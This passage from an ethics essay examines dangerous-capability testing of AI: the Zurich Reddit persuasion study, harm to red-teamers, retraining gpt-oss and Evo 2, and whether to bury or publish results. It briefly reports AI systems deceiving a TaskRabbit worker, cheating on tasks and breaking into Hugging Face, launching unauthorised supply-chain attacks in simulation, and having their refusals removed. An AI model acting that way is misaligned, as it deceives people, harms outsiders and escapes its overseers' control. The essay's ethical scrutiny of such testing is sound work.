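Shevlane and colleagues count persuasion and manipulation among the dangerous capabilities developers should test for. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Members award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind, which gave the researchers a convenient measure of persuasion.

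The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some came from a model with general instructions, and some from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. For others, a second model guessed the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the person who had posted the opinion, and the researchers used these guesses to personalise the reply. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The draft was never peer-reviewed, and the researchers could not be sure that every delta came from a person.

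Some of the comments included invented life stories. One account posed as a male victim of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent, which was false. The forum also prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the plan in 2024 and considered the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

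The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after collecting their data. The moderators made it public in April 2025, complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risk of harm, such as trauma, was minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish.

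Their decision made no difference to the people they had already deceived. A member who had confided in a supposed rape survivor would have been in the same position if the paper had appeared in a leading journal. Version (b) fits this case well.

The researchers could reply that people argue differently when they know they are talking to a machine, so asking for consent would have spoiled the test. They said they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. And if propagandists already use AI on such forums, knowing how well it works is useful. But the researchers could have studied the question in other ways. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on posts from the same forum without experimenting on its members. Researchers can also recruit volunteers, deceive them about some details and explain the deception afterward. These methods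 are less realistic, but they would still have shown whether AI arguments can change people's minds.

Research ethics sometimes permits studies without consent. The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which cover health research, allow an ethics committee to waive consent if the study would not be feasible without the waiver, poses minimal risk and has important social value. Under this rule, the intended use of a result can help justify testing without consent. The Zurich experiment would have had trouble qualifying, because the alternatives were feasible and a false story about rape does not obviously pose only minimal risk.

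The evaluators who had GPT-4 deceive a TaskRabbit worker also used someone without consent, though on a much smaller scale. They may have a better defence, since the deception concerned one small job and involved nothing as personal as sexual abuse. They could still have hired someone who had agreed to take part in a study.

### Harm to red-teamers

Red-teamers usually know what the work involves, but it can still harm them. A person testing whether a model will help with child abuse or encourage suicide may have to write in the voice of an abuser or a suicidal teenager for hours at a time. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue that this can harm red-teamers' mental health in ways that reading disturbing material does not, because red-teamers have to help produce it. They compare red-teaming with the work of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and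 content moderators, and suggest borrowing protections from those professions.

There is little evidence of how often red-teamers are harmed. Pendse and colleagues argue largely from these parallels and do not estimate a rate. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from language models, and those who answered a survey generally reported enjoying the work. But people who found it upsetting may have left early or skipped the survey, and chatting with a 2022 model is milder than spending months on the worst material a current one can produce.

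Consent makes this work easier to justify than the Zurich experiment, but an employer that can reduce the harm cheaply still has to do so. It can rotate workers between topics, let them refuse some topics and pay for counselling. It owes them these protections whether or not it acts on what they find.

### Making a model more dangerous in order to measure it

Some evaluators deliberately train a model to be better at causing harm. Critics compare this with gain-of-function research in virology. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* that researchers alter a pathogen's genome to give it new functions, which helps them understand how it works and develop vaccines and treatments. Some of these experiments could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some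 of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS, partly because an altered virus might escape from a laboratory. This objection applies to running the experiment, even if nobody publishes the results.

OpenAI did something similar before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that tests of the released version would miss the main danger, because a determined attacker could remove its refusals. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, and used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

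The modified gpt-oss did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its High threshold in both areas. In biology it was generally the most capable of the open-weight models in the comparison, though often by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues had not given the competing models the same training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. OpenAI did not release the modified model, described the training only in general terms and used the results in deciding to release gpt-oss.

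Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learns patterns in genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data to make it less useful for designing pathogens. Two other groups retrained the model to test whether someone could restore the missing ability.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained the model on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, and it regained some ability. On one prediction task about a virus that was not in its training data, it scored 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5 and 1 is perfect. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) also recovered some of the missing ability, and found that the original model contained useful information about viruses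 that its ordinary predictions did not reveal. They describe the recovered ability as modest and not readily exploitable.

The comparison with virology depends partly on how an accident would happen. An altered virus can infect a laboratory worker and spread without anyone's help. The retrained Evo 2 can only analyse and generate genetic sequences on a computer, so someone would have to steal it and then do difficult laboratory work to cause harm. A model that acts autonomously is more like a virus, because it can also cause harm without anyone's help. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which are the files needed to run it.

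It also matters whether the danger would exist without the experiment. A common objection to gain-of-function research is that it may create a pathogen that would never have appeared in nature. Anyone with suitable data and some computing power can retrain Evo 2, so a tester who does it first adds little to the danger and may reveal that a safeguard is weak. This defence doesn't apply to a private model that outsiders can't modify. If OpenAI trained its most capable unreleased model to attack computer networks, it would create something that might not otherwise exist for months or years.

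The AI case is worse in that AI tools cost very little to use and copy, whereas a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, as Happe and colleagues note. They suggest that review boards assess new hacking models before publication for the risk of spreading dangerous capabilities. They think a research model that could autonomously sabotage critical infrastructure should stay unpublished and run only in isolated environments.

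Version (b) is about the result of the test, so these cases, which are about the model, do not refute it. Whether it is permissible to make the dangerous model clearly depends on what the evaluator plans to do with it. Planning to put a weaponised gpt-oss online, for example, would make it wrong to train one. But the evaluator can decide separately what to do with the result. OpenAI could publish the scores and destroy the model, or leak the model and keep the scores secret. The plan for the model affects whether the test is permissible in much the same way as the locks on a virology laboratory affect whether an experiment there is permissible.

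### What ethics statements cover

Researchers who build AI hacking agents seem to pay more attention to accidents during their experiments than to later misuse of the agents. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, reviewed 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced autonomous agents for penetration testing. Of these, 91% described some protection for the experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated environment or having a person approve its actions. Only 57% mentioned that someone could misuse the agent, and 15% reported a concrete countermeasure. The review counted three kinds of countermeasure: reporting a flaw or a bypassed safeguard to the company responsible, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

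Half the papers released the agent's code or its offensive prompts. Nine described getting around a model's safeguards, and none of those nine reported telling the model's provider. Nine papers might have needed an ethics review but did not report one. In four of these, the experiments contacted only systems built for hacking practice, but did so over the public internet, where an agent could accidentally hit an unrelated third party. The incidents of 2026 suggest that Happe and Cito were right to count these four among the papers that might have needed a review.

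The gap is smaller on a more generous count. Many researchers did not say whether they had released their code, and some may have withheld it to prevent misuse. If all of them withheld it for that reason, and if general security advice also counts, 70% of the papers had at least one countermeasure. Researchers may also have taken precautions they didn't report.

Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks and capability evaluations, so their figures come from related research. Their work still shows how an evaluator could satisfy an ethics reviewer too easily. Six major security conferences had ethics rules for 2026 and reserved the right to reject papers that broke them. Happe and Cito suspect that these rules may not close the gap between documenting possible harms and preventing them, because researchers can meet most of the requirements with documentation alone.

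### Publishing and using the results of a wrongful test

If running a test was wrong, people still have to decide what to do with its results. Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, faced this question in *Ethics and Clinical Research* (1966), which described 22 medical studies he considered unethical. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients after telling them only that they would receive "some cells".

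Beecher wrote that an experiment "is ethical or not at its inception" and cannot become ethical by proving useful. This is close to version (b). He also thought journals should refuse to publish valuable data that researchers had obtained improperly. He argued that few people would run unethical experiments if they knew nobody would publish the results. Medicine would lose some knowledge, but he thought publishing the data would do medicine greater moral harm. He acknowledged that others would rather publish such data with stern editorial comment, but he doubted that editors could do this without seeming hypocritical.

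The argument from deterrence is strongest for people who want to publish. The Zurich researchers lost a paper that might have helped their careers, and other academics will have noticed. Security conferences could have a similar effect through their power to reject papers. But a developer that tests a model to decide whether to release it gets what it wants without publishing anything. Refusing to publish its results would do little to deter it, and would keep the results from people who could use them to protect themselves.

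Others reply that suppressing the data wastes what the victims suffered to produce. In the 1980s Robert Pozos, an American physiologist, wanted to use records from Dachau, where Nazi doctors had immersed prisoners in ice water. He thought the records might help rescuers treat hypothermia, and nobody could ethically repeat the experiments. Robert Berger, a surgeon, examined the records in *Nazi Science* (1990) and concluded that they were too unreliable to be useful.

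Whatever makes an AI test wrongful may also make its results worthless. Most of the OpenAI agents that were attacking Hugging Face had already got the answers to their tasks by cheating, so those answers were poor evidence that the agents could solve the tasks as intended. But the break-in was strong evidence that they could attack a real company.

Hugging Face needed to know who had attacked it, and other companies needed to know that such attacks were possible. Beecher's argument gives no reason to withhold that information, because keeping quiet would have protected OpenAI from criticism and reduced the consequences of careless testing. OpenAI was also right to use what it learned to tighten its safeguards. Ignoring the evidence because it came from a wrongful test would have exposed outsiders to the same danger again.

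Using such results to benefit the wrongdoer is harder to defend. A developer that advertised its model's skill by citing the Hugging Face break-in would profit from an injury to people who had never agreed to the test. How a test was run can therefore limit what its owner may do with the result, even if nothing the owner does later can make running the test permissible.

The Zurich findings could help Reddit detect manipulative accounts, and the researchers could share them for that purpose without publishing a paper. The members they deceived might well want this, since better detection would protect them too, but nobody asked them.

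## Whether a test is justified if nobody will use the result

According to version (c) of the separation claim, a test whose result nobody will use is just as justified overall as one that will decide a model's release. Medical ethicists have long debated the similar question of whether researchers may run a study on people if they know that nobody will benefit from the findings.

### The social value requirement

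A test is usually considered unjustified if nobody will use the result. Under the Nuremberg Code, which American judges drew up in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors, an experiment should "yield fruitful results for the good of society". *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, 2000) lists seven requirements that every clinical study has to meet. The first is what ethicists call social value, which means that the study must lead to improvements in health or knowledge. Rigorous method and consent are separate requirements, so a study of a worthless question would fail even if it were carefully designed and its participants had consented.

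The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for doctors, is less strict. As *The social value of clinical research* points out, it requires only that a study's importance outweigh its risks and burdens. A study of little value could therefore pass if its risks were small enough.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer (2015) thought the social value requirement lacked a good defence, and in *The Social Value Requirement Reconsidered* he rejected the two standard arguments for it. One is that public money should not pay for worthless research, but this has little bearing on a company that spends its own money. The other is that a worthless study exploits its participants. Wertheimer replied that researchers do not exploit people who benefit from taking part, and he thought payment could be such a benefit. He pointed out that lobster fishermen also risk their lives for pay in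 a job without much social value. The bioethicist David Resnik would keep the requirement for studies that use public resources and for those that expose people to more than minimal risk without their consent.

*In Defense of a Social Value Requirement for Clinical Research* (Wendler and Rid, 2017) answers both critics. It suggests that a dangerous and socially useless job may be acceptable if workers have no other way to meet their basic needs, whereas research is usually too brief and infrequent to support anyone. In *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement*, Hughes (2020) replies that many people in dangerous jobs could have found safer ones. He agrees with Wertheimer that research and work should follow the same rule, but thinks seriously dangerous work needs social value too.

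Hughes's reason is a version of the doctrine of double effect, under which intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen. Suppose researchers pay healthy volunteers to have a CT scan, which slightly raises their risk of cancer. If the study might help patients, a volunteer can take part for that reason and accept the risk as a side effect. If it cannot help anyone, the only reason to volunteer is the payment for taking the risk. The risk then becomes a means of earning money, and the researchers are inviting people to use themselves in that way. Many philosophers reject the doctrine, and Hughes applies his argument only to serious physical risks.

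Most paid participants in AI tests face no such risk. If Anthropic had paid its biologists to write virology protocols and then destroyed the protocols unread, Wertheimer and Hughes would have had little to object to, as long as the biologists knew this would happen.

Many red-teamers would probably want to know if nobody will use their results. Earl, Dawson and Rid (2024) argue in *The Social Value Misconception in Clinical Research* that people who join a study partly to help others can't make a good decision if they overestimate how much it will help. One of their examples is Wertheimer, who was diagnosed with leukaemia and joined a trial partly so that others might benefit. Too few patients enrolled to give meaningful results, and he argued that researchers should disclose this risk. Earl and colleagues also describe a trial of the painkiller rofecoxib that marketing executives at Merck,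 its manufacturer, designed mainly to get doctors to adopt the drug faster. A developer misleads red-teamers in much the same way if it asks them to help make AI safer after deciding to ignore what they find, even if it pays them well.

### An argument against buried tests

The social value requirement suggests an argument against version (c).

1. Running a dangerous-capability evaluation imposes risks or costs on people.
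2. Only an expected benefit can justify imposing them.
3. The benefit comes only if someone learns the result and can act on it.
4. So a test whose owner plans to bury the result is unjustified, however sound its method.

The first premise is much truer of some tests than of others. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models, but the attacks took place in simulations. Some tests are close to harmless. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise in which members of the public tried to make a film and television assistant reveal spoilers.

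Burying the result of a test like that wastes people's time and some computing power. A company may be free to waste its own money, as Wertheimer's reply implies, but a public institute has to answer for spending taxpayers' money on tests whose results nobody will use. The argument is strongest against tests that could seriously hurt someone, such as those run in an environment whose isolation might fail, as it did before the attack on Hugging Face.

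That attack also shows why Wertheimer's objection does not defeat the second premise. He defended worthless research on people who agree to take part and gain from it, but Hugging Face neither agreed nor gained. Resnik's exception for people who have not consented is about research subjects, but it applies at least as strongly to people outside the study. So even the critics' reasoning does not support a developer that puts outsiders at serious risk for a result that nobody will use.

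The benefit also has to be of the right kind. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, ask whether AI red teaming is "security theater", precautions that look reassuring but protect nobody. A developer might run a test mainly to tell customers that it had. This would benefit the developer but falsely reassure its customers, and the people the test endangered would get nothing.

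Many developers would object to the third premise on the grounds that they can use a result privately. They can, but the premise allows for this, because the person who learns the result and acts on it may work for the developer. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without guardrails, and the two worked together to strengthen GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent against biological misuse. Work like this can protect the public even if nobody publishes the results. Medical ethics guidelines also separate publication from social value. *What do international ethics guidelines say* sorts their instructions into twelve groups, with social value in one and publication and registration in another.

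Publishing a result does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Borgerson (2016), in *An Argument for Fewer Clinical Trials*, complains that doctors cannot keep up with the amount of clinical research, much of it poor. She thinks ethics committees should reduce that amount by using the requirement that research have social value. An AI developer could likewise publish an alarming score deep in a long system card and leave the people who need it no better prepared.

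The third premise needs to be corrected to cover anything useful that people learn from running a test, because a test can be useful even if nobody looks at the score. Its designers may learn how to build a better one, or staff may discover that their supposedly isolated network is connected to the internet. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* similarly counts a medical study's effects on future studies as part of its social value. With this correction, fewer tests count as unjustified. A developer that hides a score but uses the experience to fix its next evaluation has some justification for the test, though perhaps not enough.

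### The value of information

Decision theorists measure what a test result is worth by its value of information, which is the expected outcome of deciding with the result minus the expected outcome of the best decision without it.

Suppose that releasing a safe model gains 10 units, releasing a dangerous one loses 100, and holding a model back gives 0. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. Without a test, the expected outcome of releasing it is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Holding it back is slightly better, at 0. (The 10% is just above the 9% cut-off worked out earlier for the same stakes.)

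A perfect test would show whether the model is dangerous. There is a 90% chance that the test would show the model is safe, in which case the developer would release it and gain 10. Otherwise the developer would hold it back and get 0. The expected outcome is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the test is worth 9. It is worth running if its cost plus the risks to outsiders comes to less than 9.

The same perfectly accurate test is worth 0 if the developer has promised its investors a launch and will release the model whatever the result, because the expected outcome is −1 with or without the test. It is also worth 0 if the developer will hold the model back regardless, since the outcome is then 0 either way.

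Even when the developer is willing to act on the result, a test's value depends on its accuracy. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that releasing a safe model gains 10 units of value while releasing a dangerous one loses 100. If a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, there is an 81% chance that the developer releases a safe model and a 2% chance that it releases a dangerous one. The test is then worth 0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 6.1. If it caught only 20% of dangerous models, it would be worth 0.1.

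A test result can also be valuable to other people after the developer has decided what to do. Suppose the developer will release the model regardless, but hospitals and power companies could reduce the loss from a dangerous model from 100 to 60 by spending 5 on preparations. With a 10% chance of danger, preparing would save them 4 on average and cost 5, so without a test they would do nothing. If a perfect test showed that the model was dangerous, they would prepare and be 35 better off than if they had not. The test is therefore worth 0.1 × 35 = 3.5 to them, but only if someone tells them the result.

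In the imaginary virology trial, Anthropic had already settled on its biological safeguards, so the result could not help it choose them. The trial might still be worth running if Anthropic planned to give the result to a health agency or use it to prepare for a stronger model. Without any such use, the trial would be much harder to justify. So version (c) is false, at least when we know in advance how people will use the result.

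The numbers in these examples are invented, and real ones are hard to get. *Making Risk-Benefit Assessments of Medical Research Protocols* (Rajczi, 2004) argues that committees usually can't calculate whether a medical study will do more good than harm. They would have to estimate how likely it is to produce useful knowledge, which may depend on other, unfinished studies. They would also have to compare very different outcomes, such as relief from nausea and extra months of life. An AI company would have at least as much trouble quantifying the risk of a cyberattack that has never happened.

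But a value of zero is much easier to recognise. A reviewer can ask a developer which results would change its plans, and how. If the developer cannot name any such result, and nobody else will see the findings, the test has no value for any decision, whatever the true numbers are.

### Plans and later decisions

Whether it was right to run a test depends on what the testers could reasonably expect at the time. According to *Pesticide Testing on Human Subjects*, American research rules weigh a study's risks against its benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge that "may reasonably be expected to result".

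A test can be justified if the tester has good reason to expect that someone will use the result, even if nobody does for decades. In 1747 James Lind, a British naval surgeon, gave pairs of sailors with scurvy different treatments, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered within a week. The Royal Navy did not adopt citrus rations for another 50 years, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* recounts. Many people died because of the delay. But Lind had good reason to think that the navy would want a cure for scurvy, so the delay does not show that he was wrong to run the trial. If he had planned to throw away his notes, he could not have justified giving two sick men sea water, which he already thought was a bad idea.

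A red-teaming study raises the same issue. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to get round the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's avatar generator. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes the event as a collaboration between Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The researchers found 139 new ways round the safeguards and wrote a report, but the government never officially published it.

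The reason for withholding the report is disputed. Several people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult even under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. In the 2025 blog post *unofficial publication*, one participant pointed out that it was January 2025 and invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

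The study was probably justified when the researchers ran it. The companies had applied to take part, so the researchers had permission to attack their systems. Kennedy and colleagues, who include some of the organisers, say the study aimed to find weaknesses in the systems and to see whether a NIST list of AI risks was useful for this kind of testing. The study could achieve both aims without a public report. Company representatives were at the event and could take what they learned back to their engineers. The participants reportedly found some of the list's categories too vague to use, which NIST could correct.

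Withholding the report still wasted much of the study's value. Other developers could have used it to check their own systems for the same weaknesses, and the participants had given their time to a study whose report hardly anyone could read. If officials suppressed it to avoid political trouble, they wronged the public and the participants, but that would not make it wrong for the researchers to have run the study in October.

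The former employee's remark complicates this a little. If publication was already difficult, the organisers should have expected less benefit from the start and warned the participants. An agency that regularly withholds its reports can't justify the next study by saying that it expects to publish. NIST does not seem to be in that position. It published *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, on a related pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications for testing. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

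Version (c) is therefore right that if someone unexpectedly suppresses a result, the test does less good, but the decision to run it was no worse.

### Choosing not to test

If a developer will release its model whatever a test shows, the value of information from the test is zero, but only because the developer has decided to ignore the result. The developer therefore cannot use the test's lack of value as an excuse for skipping it, and still has to justify the decision to release the model regardless. In the example, that decision gives an expected outcome of −1, when the developer could have had 9 by acting on the result.

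Another developer might avoid testing because it would feel obliged to act on a bad result. After an accident, it could truthfully say that it had not known the model was dangerous. Criminal courts in several countries can treat deliberate ignorance much like knowledge, for example when a smuggler strongly suspected that his suitcase contained drugs and chose not to look inside.

The comparison is not exact. A developer that releases a model it knows is dangerous expects to lose 100. One that releases it with a 10% suspicion expects to lose only 1, so its choice is reckless but less bad, and its ignorance can reduce the blame. But ignorance is hardly an excuse if the developer skipped the test because it would have wanted to release the model even after a bad result, since it then cares as little about the danger as one that knows its model is dangerous and releases it.

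The blame the developer deserves also depends on how much reason it had to suspect danger and how easily it could have checked. Unlike a company that makes a spam filter, a company whose last model came close to a threshold for biological weapons has a strong reason to test a more capable successor.

Companies that build products on other people's models are harder to judge. Kennedy and colleagues note that these companies may be "unable or unwilling" to run up-to-date evaluations and may trust that the underlying model is safe. A small firm that adds a calendar to a well-tested model can reasonably rely on the model maker's tests. Relying on them is much harder to justify if the firm removes the model's safeguards or gives it tools for attacking networks, because the earlier tests no longer apply to what the firm is selling.

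Ignorance is also harder to excuse when a developer cannot undo its decision. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't take it back, so a test that reveals a danger a month after release is far less useful than one that reveals it beforehand. Yet evaluators have noted that open models often come out without safety testing comparable to that of closed ones, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

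Regulators can make this problem worse by punishing only developers that knew about a danger, because a developer can then protect itself by not looking. Regulators can avoid this by also asking what the developer should have known, and by treating failure to run an obvious test as a fault in itself.

Sometimes a developer has a good reason not to test. The only informative test might require training a model to attack computer networks, and the developer might doubt it could keep that model secure. The developer would not be to blame for not knowing whether its own model was dangerous, but it would still have to decide whether to release that model on the evidence it had. At a 10% chance of danger, with the stakes in the example, it should withhold the model.

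## When publishing a result could help someone do harm

A developer that tests its model must decide how much of the results to share. Scientists usually publish everything so that others can check their work. This decision is harder for dangerous-capability evaluations because some readers may want the capability for themselves.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea without any details. For instance, learning that an atomic bomb was possible gave other countries more reason to try to build one.

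Bostrom also described attention hazards, which arise when someone draws attention to information that is already public. An attacker has to work out which of many ways of doing harm are worth pursuing, and experts help him do so if they keep discussing the ones that frighten them most. This is awkward for evaluators, whose job is to find out where AI gives the most dangerous help. A published ranking of those areas could help an attacker even if every fact in it was already public.

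Secrecy can attract attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is too broad to justify secrecy on its own. His list includes the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's intellectual property and the risk that embarrassing facts about someone come out. By his definition, a developer that hides an embarrassing test result to protect itself is avoiding an information hazard, but people who argue for withholding evaluation results are usually worried about harm to the public.

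One way to tell these motives apart is to ask whether the developer would want the same passage cut from a report on a competitor's model. If not, its concern is probably commercial or reputational. The reported political reason for holding back the NIST red-teaming study would also fail this test. Motives are often mixed, though, and a result can be both embarrassing and dangerous.

Protecting people from embarrassment sometimes benefits the public. Bostrom cites a study which found that members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent once they knew that detailed transcripts would be published. A developer could reasonably keep its staff's early doubts about a test private for the same reason, but that doesn't justify hiding the score.

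### What there is to publish

The main outputs that evaluators could publish from a dangerous-capability evaluation are the headline score, the tasks, the elicitation method and any model trained for the test. A US National Academies workshop on computer-based biological research noted that people can spread outputs such as models, tools, datasets and sequences, deliberately or by accident, through code repositories, talks and social media as well as journals.

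| Output | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains | What a competitor gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | A hint about which model to try, and for what | A reason to prepare | A target to beat |
| Tasks | Some idea of what experts find difficult | A way to check the test and run it on other models | A test for its own models, or material to train them on |
| Elicitation method | A way to get more harmful help from similar models | Knowledge of what safeguards have to withstand | A way to make its own models more capable |
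| Trained model | The capability itself | Something to study and build defences against | A model to copy or improve |

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out that a publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use it but could not have discovered it themselves. They call this group the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps experts who had almost reached it. Code mainly helps less skilled people, because an expert could rewrite it after reading the paper. A trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one. Almost anyone can understand a headline score, but it gives them little they can use.

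OpenAI divided its outputs roughly along these lines when it published its scores for the modified gpt-oss but kept the model itself.

Evaluation tasks may be less dangerous than they look. An attacker would learn little from a leaked copy of the Virology Capabilities Test. The better reason to keep its questions private is that they could end up in models' training data, which would make later scores unreliable.

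### Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

The argument for withholding a dangerous result is that publishing it makes misuse more likely, that the added risk outweighs the benefit to defenders, and that anyone who publishes despite foreseeing the misuse shares responsibility for it.

Publication makes misuse more likely only if attackers don't already have the information and can't easily get it. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe respond to this kind of argument by saying we should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable. A government running a disinformation campaign may employ people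 who can rebuild a model from a research paper, but most fraudsters don't. But once the students released their version, fraudsters could use it too.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that their paper adds little to what is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore both considerations and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise five laboratories might each publish because the other four probably will, although all five would prefer that nobody did. This is a good reply to the first defence, but it is less convincing when the information is already public, because withholding something an attacker can look up protects nobody, except perhaps by not drawing attention to it.

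How much defenders gain from publication depends mainly on whether there is a good defence and how easily it spreads. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks and send users the fix automatically, so publishing the flaw usually improves security, at least if the company gets a warning first. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in offices and apartment buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe also mention criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. This kind of fraud exploits people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can change.

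Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress.

This conclusion probably applies less to evaluation results than to most AI research. A paper on how to build a model may give attackers a new ability, whereas an evaluation usually measures an ability that a model already has. The developer can also respond much as it would fix software, by improving the classifiers on its own servers for every user at once. It can't do this for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

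Publishing a result may be right even if it makes an attack more likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that would do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 1 unit a year. Publishing raises the chance to 1.2% but allows hospitals to prepare. If their preparations reduce the harm from an attack by a quarter, the expected harm falls to 0.9 units. If they reduce it by only a tenth, the expected harm rises to 1.08. On these numbers, publishing is worthwhile if the preparations reduce the harm from an attack by more than a sixth.

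Some defenders would learn little from publication because they already know about the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and might well discover a threat to its platform before anyone publishes it. A hospital or a local water company is unlikely to test frontier models, so it relies much more on others to warn it.

### Responsibility for what others do

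If someone uses an evaluator's published result to do harm, one might think that the attacker alone is responsible, because the attacker freely chose to misuse it. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended a version of this view, on which a second person's free and deliberate act normally breaks the causal link between the first person's act and the harm.

But there are exceptions. In 1948 the English Court of Appeal heard the case of a decorator who was working alone in a client's house and left it unlocked while he went to get wallpaper. A thief walked in and stole some jewellery. Although the thief was more to blame, the court held the decorator liable because he had a duty to take reasonable care of the house, and a theft was just the kind of harm that locking the door would have prevented.

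An evaluator that holds a model trained to attack computer networks is in a similar position. It controls something dangerous that few others have, and the obvious risks to guard against are theft and misuse.

Someone who writes a microbiology textbook can also foresee that a reader might misuse it. We don't blame them for this, because the book is very useful to students and gives an attacker little that they couldn't find elsewhere. A publisher is responsible for foreseeable misuse only if the risk was unreasonable, given the benefits and the alternatives. If publishing a result can be expected to prevent more harm than it causes, an evaluator can publish it without blame, even if an attacker later reads it.

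The objection about free choice also has the odd consequence that an evaluator would bear no responsibility for an attack, whatever it did with a dangerous result. If the attacker's decision cleared everyone else of responsibility, it would clear an evaluator that withheld a warning as well as one that published instructions for an attack.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

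In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, made a non-binding recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. *Science* said its response would depend on whether the government had a plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them. Officials never found a workable way to do this, partly for legal reasons.

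The researchers paused their work in January 2012. In February, a meeting of mostly flu experts at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its mind, supporting full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions made clearer how dangerous the viruses were (ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died). The board had also heard more about how the findings could help health authorities watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence.

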